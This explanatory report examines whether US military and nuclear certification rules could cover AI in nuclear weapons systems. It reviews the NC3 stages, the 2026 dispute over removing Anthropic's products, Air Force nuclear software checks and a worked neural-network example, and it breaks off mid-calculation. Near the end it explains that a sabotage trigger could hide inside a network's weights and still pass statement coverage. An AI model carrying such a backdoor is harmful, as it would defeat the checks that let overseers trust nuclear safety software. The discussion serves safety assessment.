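# Certifying AI for nuclear weapons systems: what existing military and nuclear standards cover and what they leave out

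## What does it mean to certify a military AI system, and where could AI enter nuclear weapons systems?

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets a defined standard for a defined use. The United States certifies its nuclear weapons, the aircraft and missiles that carry them, and the software that controls them under some of the strictest rules in any armed force. The US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, also has rules for testing artificial intelligence (AI). The claim examined here is that no published framework combines these two sets of rules and credibly covers AI in nuclear weapons systems.

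The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative came close to making this claim in September 2026, when it wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering nuclear systems while the frameworks for managing the consequences were missing. The claim can only cover published rules, because there may be classified standards that nobody without a clearance can read or judge. Most of the public evidence is also American, so much less is known about the other nuclear-armed states.

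### Definitions

A hypothetical program receives infrared images from a satellite and labels each one "missile launch" or "no launch". Under its written requirements (the numbers are invented), it must catch 99 of every 100 launches and raise a false alarm on at most one in 10,000 images that show no launch.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers would run the program on images whose correct labels they know, count the errors and compare the counts with the two limits.

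*Validation* means checking that the requirements and the system suit the real task. The program could pass verification but fail validation because its specification was bad. Suppose the satellite sends a million images a day and almost none show a launch. At the permitted error rate, the program would raise about 100 false alarms a day, too many for any warning centre to handle.

*Test and evaluation* (T&E) is the broader process of gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. For the classifier, it might include laboratory tests, months on a live satellite feed with operators on shift, and deliberate attempts to fool it.

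*Certification* then applies to a use as well as to a piece of software. An authority might certify the classifier for telling analysts which images to look at first. That certificate would not cover using it to send alerts straight to a command centre, even if the code were identical. A former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery similarly argues in *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, that the Pentagon should accredit AI models for specific uses instead of seeking a general seal of approval. The piece also argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems already provides the standard. If that were true for nuclear functions too, it would undercut the claim under examination, but the piece is about military AI in general.

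An *assurance case* is a structured set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. The top claim might be that the classifier is safe to use for directing analysts' attention. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence, such as that the classifier catches launches at the required rate and that nobody has tampered with its training images. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a specific step in the argument. For example, she can accept every test result and still deny that the results support any conclusion about a missile type absent from the image library.

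*Treaty verification*, despite its similar name, is a different activity, in which one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement. If two states promised never to let such a classifier trigger a launch, treaty verification would mean each state checking whether the other had kept that promise.

### Learning systems

A programmer could write the launch classifier by hand: label an image sequence a launch if a hot spot exceeds a set brightness, moves, and lasts longer than a set number of seconds. A reviewer could read that rule and dispute it. A *learning system* gets its behaviour from data instead. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it an image, compare its output with the correct label, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions,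 the network labels most of the training images correctly, and the developers freeze the weights, leaving a program that contains no written rule for recognising a launch.

How much there is to check depends on the kind of system. A fixed classifier has frozen weights and a short list of possible outputs, two in this example. A language model, which developers train to predict the next fragment of text, can produce practically any text. Given the same description of the heat signature twice, it might write two different paragraphs on whether the plume resembles a launch. An agentic system uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools and a memory. It might request another satellite pass, search a database of known test ranges and draft the warning message itself. Ordinary testing practice rests on assumptions that hold for the classifier but not for the agent, such as a known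 list of outputs.

### From warning sensor to warhead

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that US NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems, most of which also serve conventional missions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the governing principle as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. Nuclear surety is the US term for the combined safety, security and control of the weapons, and four surety standards set out what it requires.

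Infrared satellites and ground radars come first in the sequence. Hays traces their automation back to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s US warning satellites were separating missile plumes from background clutter automatically. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated. None of this requires a learning system, since programmers can write signal-processing rules by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) states that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, but this is of limited use to a certifier because it groups hand-written rules with trained networks. On modern AI, Hays reports exploration of tools that would help tell real threats from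 space debris or reflected sunlight. Hays also reports US Missile Defense Agency experiments with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter, but neither effort is evidence of a fielded system.

Officers must then assess whether the signals amount to an attack. An intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes for this, and a submarine-launched one only minutes. Hays sees a real case for AI at this step, because clearer data would leave more time for more people to confer. But US practice depends on independent sensors confirming one another, and he warns that faster automated processing could skip that confirmation. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from many sensors, reduce false alarms and confirm threats sooner, but they infer this from official priorities and do not describe a working system. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*,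 from June 2026, argues from contracts, government documents and officers' remarks that the military is increasingly building AI into systems for predicting a nuclear launch before it happens. The article is polemical, and its evidence concerns where the technology is heading.

Officials have commented most on decision support, meaning tools that gather, rank or summarise information and options for a human who decides. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that his command was developing such tools with AI, as TWZ reported in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). A month later he said that if the president asked how to carry out a course of action, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He told the Senate in March 2025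 that AI would speed human decisions and stay subordinate to human authority.

These statements seem to conflict with two others. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, so his view deserves some weight. Cotton was most likely talking about planning and intelligence work around the formal procedures, which would reconcile the statements, though the boundary is not sharp. Saltini and colleagues, by contrast, judge it "highly likely" that integration has begun. Part of their evidence is research partnerships between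 AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence about command systems because other people build those systems for another purpose.

Later reports have not settled the matter. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Adm. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside NC3 modernisation, but his remark does not specify where the AI would go.

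Shanahan worries more about AI outside NC3. AI in conventional sensors, intelligence analysis and information networks can shape what a president believes about an adversary, and the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI was involved. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A certification regime built around weapons and their control software could leave out a language model that summarises intelligence reports, because the model has no connection to any weapon.

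Officials are most categorical about keeping a human in control of authorisation. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, the Air Force staff officer responsible for nuclear integration, told a 2025 panel that a human, the president, would always make the decision to employ a nuclear weapon. The best-known precedent for automating this step is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official, which still left a person at the end of the chain. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, so the use of AI at this step is at least under discussion.

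Once a president has decided, commanders send the order as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite routes at once. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, told the same 2025 panel that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route, because a human operator could not tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised. He was describing an aspiration. Such a routing tool would never alter the order, but a bad choice of route could stop it from arriving, which would be a failure on the "always" side of always/never. Cybersecurity is further along. Scharre and Depp name it as an area where work on bringing AI into NC3 continues, which is about as close as the public record comes to AI inside the system itself.

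There is little public information about AI systems that learn from data aboard nuclear-armed missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of the relevant software is secret, so this is only weak evidence that such systems are absent. Some aircraft, such as the F-15E and certain F-35As, can carry both conventional and nuclear bombs, so an AI tool that the Air Force adds for conventional missions could unintentionally end up alongside nuclear functions. Russia is developing nuclear-armed underwater drones, which must use some navigation software, but it is not publicly known whether that software learns from data.

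The permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents arming without an authorised code, is the last technical barrier on most US weapons. Hays discusses only the possibility that AI might help authenticate orders or detect tampering here. But designers made these locks to slow the process down, and an AI tool built for speed would work against that purpose.

Maintenance and stockpile work has the clearest public record. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force has described using AI to predict when NC3 equipment needs repair or upgrading. OpenAI has a partnership with Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads. Saltini and colleagues report that cleared researchers there can test OpenAI's reasoning models on advanced research tasks, including nuclear scenarios. They also report that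 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a classified collaboration with the NNSA in April 2024 to evaluate its models' performance and risks in the nuclear domain. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is very different from using it to maintain them, but public descriptions do not always distinguish the two.

Shanahan regards warhead design and weapon safety as areas where AI can add value with minimal risk. This may understate the risk, because a model that predicts which components will age badly also influences which components nobody inspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* treats stockpile work and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) together, and notes that public research has focused more on strategic stability than on the technical problems of the AI systems.

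### The March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's products

A 2026 dispute seemed to show that a commercial model had already reached nuclear systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* relays a Washington Post account that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming intercontinental missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on the company on 27 February.

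On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News broke the story in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that the memo was genuine. *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), from the weapons manufacturer General Atomics, gives the memo's title as "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems". Alper (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, that officials were to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Davies could grant exemptions where no alternative existed.

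The order does not prove that Claude was running in any nuclear system, because an official can rank the most sensitive places for a product's removal without knowing whether it is in any of them. Neither CBS News nor Alper reported a confirmed nuclear use. CBS News reported that Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that Claude's main military task was sifting intelligence reports. That makes Shanahan's indirect route plausible in this case but doesn't establish it.

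The Pentagon may not have had a full inventory either. *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products and report it by 1 August. Software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. A second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk and moved the Pentagon-wide deadline to 29 September.

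On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, and found that the department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how the company's technology works (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, so the removal could continue. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anyone certifying a commercial model for nuclear use would have to address the same concern, because a certificate means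 little if the supplier can later alter the software without the certifier's knowledge.

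## How are nuclear weapons and their software certified today?

The "always" and "never" demands on a nuclear weapon conflict. Every extra lock, code or consent switch makes an unauthorised detonation less likely, but it could also break and block an authorised one. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020) distinguishes between the two kinds of failure. Suppose a crew member tells a weapon to prearm, a reversible first step towards using it. If the software fails to pass on the command, the weapon is unreliable but still safe. If the crew member later withdraws a prearm command and the software fails to pass on the withdrawal, the Air Force counts that as a safety failure. Software that detects a serious fault in this command path must stop sending commands that move the weapon towards use and return to a safe state.

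The Air Force also says that no rule in the manual makes a weapon less reliable. This is hard to accept as stated, because software that followed the rules exactly would still block a genuine order if it wrongly diagnosed a serious fault.

### The surety standards and the numerical limits

The Pentagon's four surety standards, as they appear in the US Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023), which amends the manual on weapon system design, require "positive measures" to:

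1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield after an accident or after a crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without an emergency war order or direction from competent authority;
3. prevent those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. keep the weapons adequately secure.

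All four standards address the "never" requirement. An older definition of surety, in the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, also included keeping weapons reliable enough for their mission, but none of the four standards requires a weapon to work.

Numerical limits on the chance of accidental nuclear detonation support the standards. In normal conditions, the Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will produce a nuclear detonation before it receives the signals that enable and arm it. The US Air Force applies the same figure to each weapon over its life in the stockpile. It also sets a limit of one in a million for each weapon exposed to abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship. A nuclear detonation here means one with a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. If each weapon in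 a stockpile of 4,000 (a round number for illustration) only just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of any accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions over all their lifetimes would be about four in a million.

Designers argue for such a figure from physics, because nobody could confirm it by watching weapons and counting accidents. They put barriers in the warhead that block stray electricity from the detonators and open only to a signal pattern that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. They also choose some essential components that will fail early in a fire, so that the weapon is inoperable before the barriers fail. Engineers can test each of these parts without a nuclear explosion. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then assess the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type each year, according to The Cipher Brief's *What's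 Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?*, and the head of STRATCOM separately assesses the stockpile's military effectiveness.

These limits apply to the warhead's design, not to the software that carries commands to it. The US Air Force has separate limits for faults in the aircraft and missiles, but people who quote the one-in-a-billion figure often leave those limits out.

| Unintended event in normal conditions | Must be less likely than |
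|---|---|
| False authorisation to use the weapon | No figure |
| Transmission of the prearm command | 1 in a million per aircraft or missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's motor | 1 in 10 million per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Programmed launch of a ground-based missile | 1 in a trillion per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Release of a bomb or missile from a locked rack | 1 in a million per weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
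| Release from an unlocked rack | 1 in 1,000 each time a crew unlocks it |

Every piece of certified equipment that connects to one of these functions must be shown to meet the relevant limit. Software in a missile's launch controls is therefore subject to a numerical limit indirectly, as part of that equipment.

Authorisation has no numerical requirement because engineers who evaluate a nuclear-capable aircraft must assume that someone has already activated the authorisation device, so the rest of the aircraft has to be safe without it. The Air Force controls authorisation through design rules instead. Neither a single component failure nor any two independent human errors or unauthorised acts may authorise a weapon. In ground-based missile systems, no single operator may be able to send the authorisation and launch command. These rules are sensible, but they don't provide an estimate of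 how likely a false authorisation is, and they don't cover a genuine authorisation that a president gives because of a false warning.

### Following a program through certification

Suppose a contractor rewrites the program that carries a bomber crew's consent from a cockpit switch to the bomb. *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), a US Air Force instruction last amended in March 2026, sets out the steps that follow. The manager responsible for the bomber files a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and its possible effects. The certification division of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the offices responsible for each part of the process. If they see no impact, the division says so in a letter and the process ends. Otherwise, the division lists the certification tasks, and the manager turns the list into a detailed Certification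 Requirements Plan.

The impact statement must include a trace of the Critical Signals, the actions or messages that help ready, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. The US Air Force requires the trace to run from human intent, meaning the action of an authorised person, to the function that the signal activates in the weapon. For every component on that path, the engineers record how it could affect the signal and what protects the signal from it. In the bomber, the components might be the switch, a cockpit processor, a data link, the new program and the bomb's interface.

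Under the Air Force's definition, a component has an impact on a Critical Signal only if its design lets it interpret the signal, or if it could change the signal in a way that wrongly activates a weapon function or stops the system from returning to a safe state. A converter that changes an encrypted prearm message from one digital format to another, for example, carries the signal without having an impact on it. The converter has no key, so it cannot interpret the message or meaningfully alter it, and the receiver can check that the message is intact.

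A person must initiate every signal towards use. The Air Force warns designers against a system that would prearm a weapon automatically unless the operator threw a switch to stop it. Software may issue the final, irreversible signal to launch or release only after two distinct human actions. If those actions come earlier in the sequence, for example as authorisation and prearming, the software may then send the final signal automatically. Cancelling takes a single human action. Software may also start a Safing Command, the signal that makes a weapon safe, without a human action, because the Air Force treats human intent as implicit in that command.

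The checking organisation then turns the plan into Nuclear Safety Objectives, which are high-level goals, and breaks these down into Nuclear Safety Requirements, which are specific enough to test. In an invented example for the bomber, an objective might be that the bomb receives a prearm command only after the crew consents, and a requirement under it might be that the program discards any prearm command that arrives while the consent switch is off. The organisation has to show that every objective comes from the plan, that every requirement comes from an objective, and that the objectives and requirements cover everything in the plan. It bases its test procedures and tools on the requirements. Most of this is verification, although the checkers must also use data that represent real operations.

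### Three levels of checking

The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides how demanding the check should be. If an update doesn't change the nuclear code and is unlikely to affect it, the branch can require only *regression testing*. The developers then rerun their existing tests, concentrating on where the new software interacts with nuclear software, to confirm that Critical Signals still work only with authorisation and that Safing Commands still get through.

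In a *Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation* (NSATE), an organisation independent of the developers examines the software's requirements, design and code and checks that it complies with the nuclear safety rules. The Air Force uses NSATE for components that carry targeting data within an aircraft or missile, for much of the equipment that tests nuclear systems, and for custom weapon-system software that relays Critical Signals.

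Software that can start, change or validate a Critical Signal needs a *Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis* (NSCCA), and so does any other software that runs in the same section of memory. If the contractor put a map display in the same section as the new consent program, the display would need an NSCCA too. This gives engineers a strong reason to keep nuclear functions small and separate.

For both NSATE and NSCCA, the checkers must be independent of the developers in management, finances and technical work. The two groups cannot belong to the same company. If both work for the government, they may not share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A former checker may not join the developers of the same program for at least three years, or for the length of the last software release cycle if that was longer.

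The checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their methods and plans from the developers, which protects their independence. Their error reports should not contain enough detail for a developer to work out which procedure found the error. The US Air Force does not explain why, but a developer who knew the tests could write code that passed them without being safe.

The checkers also obtain their own copies of the development tools, from the original supplier where possible. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into the instructions a processor runs, could insert malicious instructions that don't appear in the source code. The Air Force therefore requires developers to acquire compilers in ways that prevent this, such as "blind buys," in which the seller cannot tell that the customer builds nuclear weapons.

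At the end, the checkers compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program that the developers delivered. A match shows that the program that will run was built from the source code they examined. The Air Force may use only certified configurations operationally, so if a supplier quietly changed the program afterwards, the software would no longer match its certificate. This is directly relevant to the fear about Claude that the appeals court found reasonable in September 2026, but the procedure works only if the checkers have the source code and can rebuild the program from it.

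### What an NSCCA has to show

An NSATE team checks whether the software does what it should. An NSCCA team must also show that the system performs authorised functions when it receives authorisation "and nothing else". This is much harder than checking the short list of things a program should do, because there is no end to the things it should not do. In the bomber, a tester can press the consent switch and watch the prearm command appear. To rule out every other route to that command, she has to consider what happens if two messages arrive at once, if a sensor sends an impossible value, or if the processor restarts halfway through.

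The other difference is that an NSCCA team looks for deliberate faults, while the checkers in an NSATE assume that any fault is an honest mistake. The NSCCA team must write its own procedures for finding sabotage before it sees any that the developers wrote for the same purpose. It also keeps a secure record of who changed which file, to protect its own work from saboteurs. If the team finds something that looks deliberate, it reports it directly to the Safety Center.

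A thousand successful test runs are good evidence against an accidental fault that would show up at random, but much weaker evidence against sabotage, because an insider could write code that stays dormant until a certain date or input. The checkers can look for such a trigger in the source code, and the Air Force requires them to evaluate the software at that level, not just through its documentation. Whether anyone could do the same with a neural network is a separate question.

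An NSCCA is a human judgement based on inspection, analysis and testing, and the Air Force does not claim that it amounts to a mathematical proof. It says that inspection and analysis can generally show compliance with the rules, but that running the software is more likely to reveal odd behaviour in complex systems. The software's design helps make this evaluation possible. Developers must isolate critical functions from everything else, and the lowest-level components that start or carry a Critical Signal may have no other purpose. The checkers are therefore trying to rule out unwanted behaviour in a small program, which is much more feasible than doing so in a large one.

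### Approval, deviations and exemptions

When the checks are complete, the Safety Center decides whether to issue a Nuclear Safety Design Certification letter. The letter is only one part of US Air Force nuclear certification. The aircraft and weapon must also be physically and electrically compatible, the written procedures must be approved, and a senior Pentagon official must approve the safety rules for operating the weapon system. The first unit to use the equipment then has to train its people, screen them for reliability and, if the plan requires it, pass an inspection. After these steps, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs the final summary. The item goes on the Master Nuclear Certification List, which units must consult before using equipment with nuclear weapons. An item with the status "Design" has passed the engineering stage but is not yet allowed to support nuclear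 operations.

The Safety Center certifies a software release as a whole and may reject a partial release with a known problem. The US Air Force also forbids updating nuclear critical software through continuous delivery, the common commercial practice of sending out frequent updates after automated tests. Other software on the same aircraft may be updated this way if it only receives information from the nuclear critical software and sends no data or commands back.

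A program that breaks a rule can still be certified. Its manager applies for a deviation, and the US Air Force requires an assessment of how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. The manager records any steps to reduce the risk, and an official with the proper authority formally accepts the remaining risk. Some procedure like this is probably unavoidable, since aircraft and missiles stay in service for decades while the rules change. But a certified program may comply fully or may have a deviation whose risk an official accepted, and an outsider usually couldn't tell which.

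The exemptions from nuclear safety certification matter especially for AI. The software rules cover programs that receive, store, process or send data to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon, along with software that connects to them. But the US Air Force exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification, reasoning that the operator supplies human intent by entering the targeting data. A planning tool could therefore recommend a route and a target, and the Air Force would still count human intent as beginning when the operator types that recommendation into the aircraft. Some commercial software that controls storage and maintenance buildings can also be exempt, for instance if it has been on sale for at least five years and the Air Force uses it as its makers intended.

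The list of functions does not include early-warning analysis or advice to the president. Both come before the human action from which a Critical Signal starts. Shanahan's worry about AI-written intelligence summaries therefore concerns a part of the process that these software rules were not meant to cover. Other rules may govern the systems used there, but an NSCCA of the bomber's software would not assess those systems.

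### Testing the chain of command

Certifying a bomber and its bomb does not guarantee that an order will reach the crew. STRATCOM has a separate instruction, SI 526-01, for testing weapons and measuring how well orders get through. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a partly redacted copy, dated June 2020, through a freedom of information request. STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) explains and criticises the instruction's methods. Its author, Peter Hayes, directs the institute and is not the Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.

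STRATCOM defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message, the coded order to use nuclear weapons, and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The measurement runs from transmission of the message to weapon release. Within a time limit, the crew has to receive, decode and authenticate the message and operate any permissive action link.

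Weapon system reliability is a different quantity. It is the probability that a warhead will detonate at or over its intended point, leaving enemy action aside. STRATCOM uses it to calculate the probability of arrival:

$$P_A = \text{PLS} \times \text{WSR} \times \text{PTP} \times (1 - P_{\text{CLIP}})$$

PLS is the probability that the weapon survives until launch, WSR is weapon system reliability, PTP is the probability of getting through enemy defences, and $P_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the probability of hitting terrain on the way. Planners multiply the result by the probability that a detonation does the desired damage. The calculation does not include the reliability of command procedures; it assumes that the crew has received a valid order and acted on it.

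Hayes shows what this could hide with invented numbers. If a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order, the combined probability is

$$0.90 \times 0.85 = 0.765,$$

and not 0.90. (The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent.) In the passages he quotes, STRATCOM states that it collects the command figure to identify deficiencies and trends and does not use it for weapon reliability, but gives no reason for the exclusion.

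A 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, offers a plausible reason for leaving the command network out of the weapon figure. The analysis, which Hayes cites, argues that nobody can give a command network in wartime a single meaningful probability of working. Engineers can fire a sample of missiles and count the failures, but communications during a nuclear attack would change from minute to minute as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. Including a peacetime command figure could make the result look more complete than it is. But if it is left out, a planner may forget that the calculation assumes the order was transmitted perfectly.

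STRATCOM tests the command chain. Where feasible, every flight test should begin with an exercise version of the Emergency Action Message, so that the test covers the crew as well as the missile. Twice a year, missile crews simulate a launch, up to and including turning the keys. STRATCOM also grades the radio link between launch control aircraft and missile silos, rating 99 per cent connectivity over a year as satisfactory and anything under 96 per cent as unacceptable. Hayes found no stated method for lowering the figure for command procedures as a whole when this link gets a poor grade.

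The public does not know the overall probability that an order would produce the intended detonation, because the actual figures are classified, the formula leaves out the command chain, and each service chooses its own way of calculating the command figure, subject to STRATCOM's approval. STRATCOM may have a better combined estimate that it keeps secret. Hayes makes a strong case that the calculation has a gap. He also argues that these methods could give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The effect on a president is speculation, since the instruction doesn't show whether presidents see the numbers or how they use them.

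The command figure also measures only the "always" side: it estimates how often crews would carry out a valid order. There is no matching public estimate of how often a false order might get through. The figure also excludes everything before transmission, so if AI made warnings less accurate but message delivery faster, the measured reliability of command procedures would go up.

### Beyond the US Air Force

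The manuals described here bind the Air Force and the Space Force. The Navy's submarine-launched missiles are subject to the same Pentagon surety standards, but not to these Air Force software rules. The certification criteria also apply to NATO allies whose aircraft would carry American bombs. The US Air Force may not let a foreign force use US nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that the force's weapon systems, equipment and procedures meet those criteria.

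Britain has a Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator inside the Ministry of Defence, while the civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the sites where Britain builds its warheads. France also has a dedicated safety authority for defence nuclear activities. The existence of these regulators does not show whether they require anything like an NSCCA. Russia and China call for even more caution, because their certification practices cannot be inferred from American manuals.

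## Could a neural network pass the nuclear software rules?

No rule in the US Air Force's software manual for nuclear certification mentions machine learning. A learning system would have to satisfy rules suited to hand-written programs, and a small example shows how fully it could do so.

Suppose engineers train a neural network to check a weapon's navigation data. The weapon system has two independent sources, an inertial unit that tracks its own movements and a radar, and each reports a position as three numbers. The normal disagreement between them varies from place to place in ways that are hard to write down, so the engineers train the network on recorded flights instead of setting a fixed limit. The network takes the six numbers $x_1, \dots, x_6$, passes them through 64 simple units and produces a score:

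$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{64} v_j \max\Big(0,\; c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

If $s$ is above zero, the system accepts the position and the weapon may arm. Otherwise it rejects the position. The weights $w$, $c$, $v$ and $b$ contain 513 numbers, which the engineers freeze after training. The rest of the program is a few lines of C.

How strictly the US Air Force would check this network depends on its job. Confirming the location before the weapon's fuze can operate, which the Air Force calls Navigation Validation, is a Critical Signal. A network that does this needs an NSCCA, the strictest of the three checks. A wrongly blocked release counts as a reliability failure rather than a safety failure. A network that could only block a launch or release, and played no part in Navigation Validation, would not need even the middle level of checking. The program office would only have to record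 its reasoning, provided the network did not share memory with nuclear critical software.

### The weights count as software

The 513 weights are data, but they have to be certified together with the C code. The US Air Force's definition of software includes external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does, and the weights clearly fit that description.

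The table applies the main rules to the example, with the Air Force's paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Rule | Could the network meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program cannot modify its own instructions (8.4) | Yes | Training is over, and the program only reads the weights. |
| Only the certified version goes into service (8.3.3) | Yes | Engineers can compare the code and weights bit for bit with the certified copy. |
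| Developers use Ada, C or C++ (9.2.2) | Yes | The calculation needs only ordinary C. |
| The program uses the same memory layout on every run (9.2.5) | Yes | The network never changes size, so every weight can have a fixed address. |
| Execution is deterministic (8.16.2) | Yes | The program does the same sums in the same order every time, and the rule binds only software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands. |
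| There is no unused code, preferably shown by statement coverage (8.15.1.3) | In form only | One or two inputs run every line and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour on other inputs. |
| The program validates data from uncertified equipment (8.13.5) | In form only | Ordinary code can reject an impossible altitude, but six plausible numbers can still form a combination unlike anything in the training data. |
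| Checkers rebuild the program and compare it with the delivered one (4.6.2) | In form only | A match shows that the delivered program contains the expected weights, but it doesn't show that the training was sound. |
| Source code is "intelligible and easily audited" (4.4.3.1) | With difficulty | An auditor can follow the C code, but reading the weights won't tell her which positions the network accepts. |
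| Developers break the software down by function (8.2.7) | With difficulty | "Check the position" can be a separate function, but training spreads the work inside it across all 64 units. |
| Engineers trace requirements down to the lowest unit and to the tests (4.2 to 4.4, 8.2.3) | With difficulty | They can trace a requirement to the whole network, but not to the weights that fulfil it. |
| The software detects faults that affect Critical Signals (8.10.5) | With difficulty | A wrong "accept" looks exactly like a right one, so the program has no obvious fault to detect. |
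| The system performs authorised functions "and nothing else" (4.6.4) | Not through ordinary testing | Testers would have to rule out a wrong "accept" for every combination of inputs. |

The network does well on rules about how a program is stored and run. These rules would exclude a system that kept learning in service. Such a system might not break the rule against self-modifying code, since it would change its weights, not its instructions. However, after its first update it would no longer match the certified version.

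### Running every line of a network

Statement coverage means running a program on test inputs and recording which lines run. The US Air Force recommends it solely to prove that the program contains no unused code. This is a sensible precaution with hand-written software. If a saboteur adds a function that activates on a certain date, that function normally needs its own lines of code. Ordinary tests won't run those lines, and the coverage record will show that they were not run.

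The network runs the same lines of code for every input, so a single test position executes all of them, or two if the program has separate lines for accepting and rejecting. A hidden behaviour would need no extra code, because it could be encoded in the same 513 numbers that produce the normal behaviour. Test coverage would therefore be complete whether or not anyone had tampered with the training.

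The number of different things that those few lines can do is large. Each unit is either switched off, when its sum is negative, or switched on. The boundary between the two cuts the six-dimensional space of inputs in half, and 64 such cuts can divide the space into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{64}{k} \approx 83 \text{ million}$$

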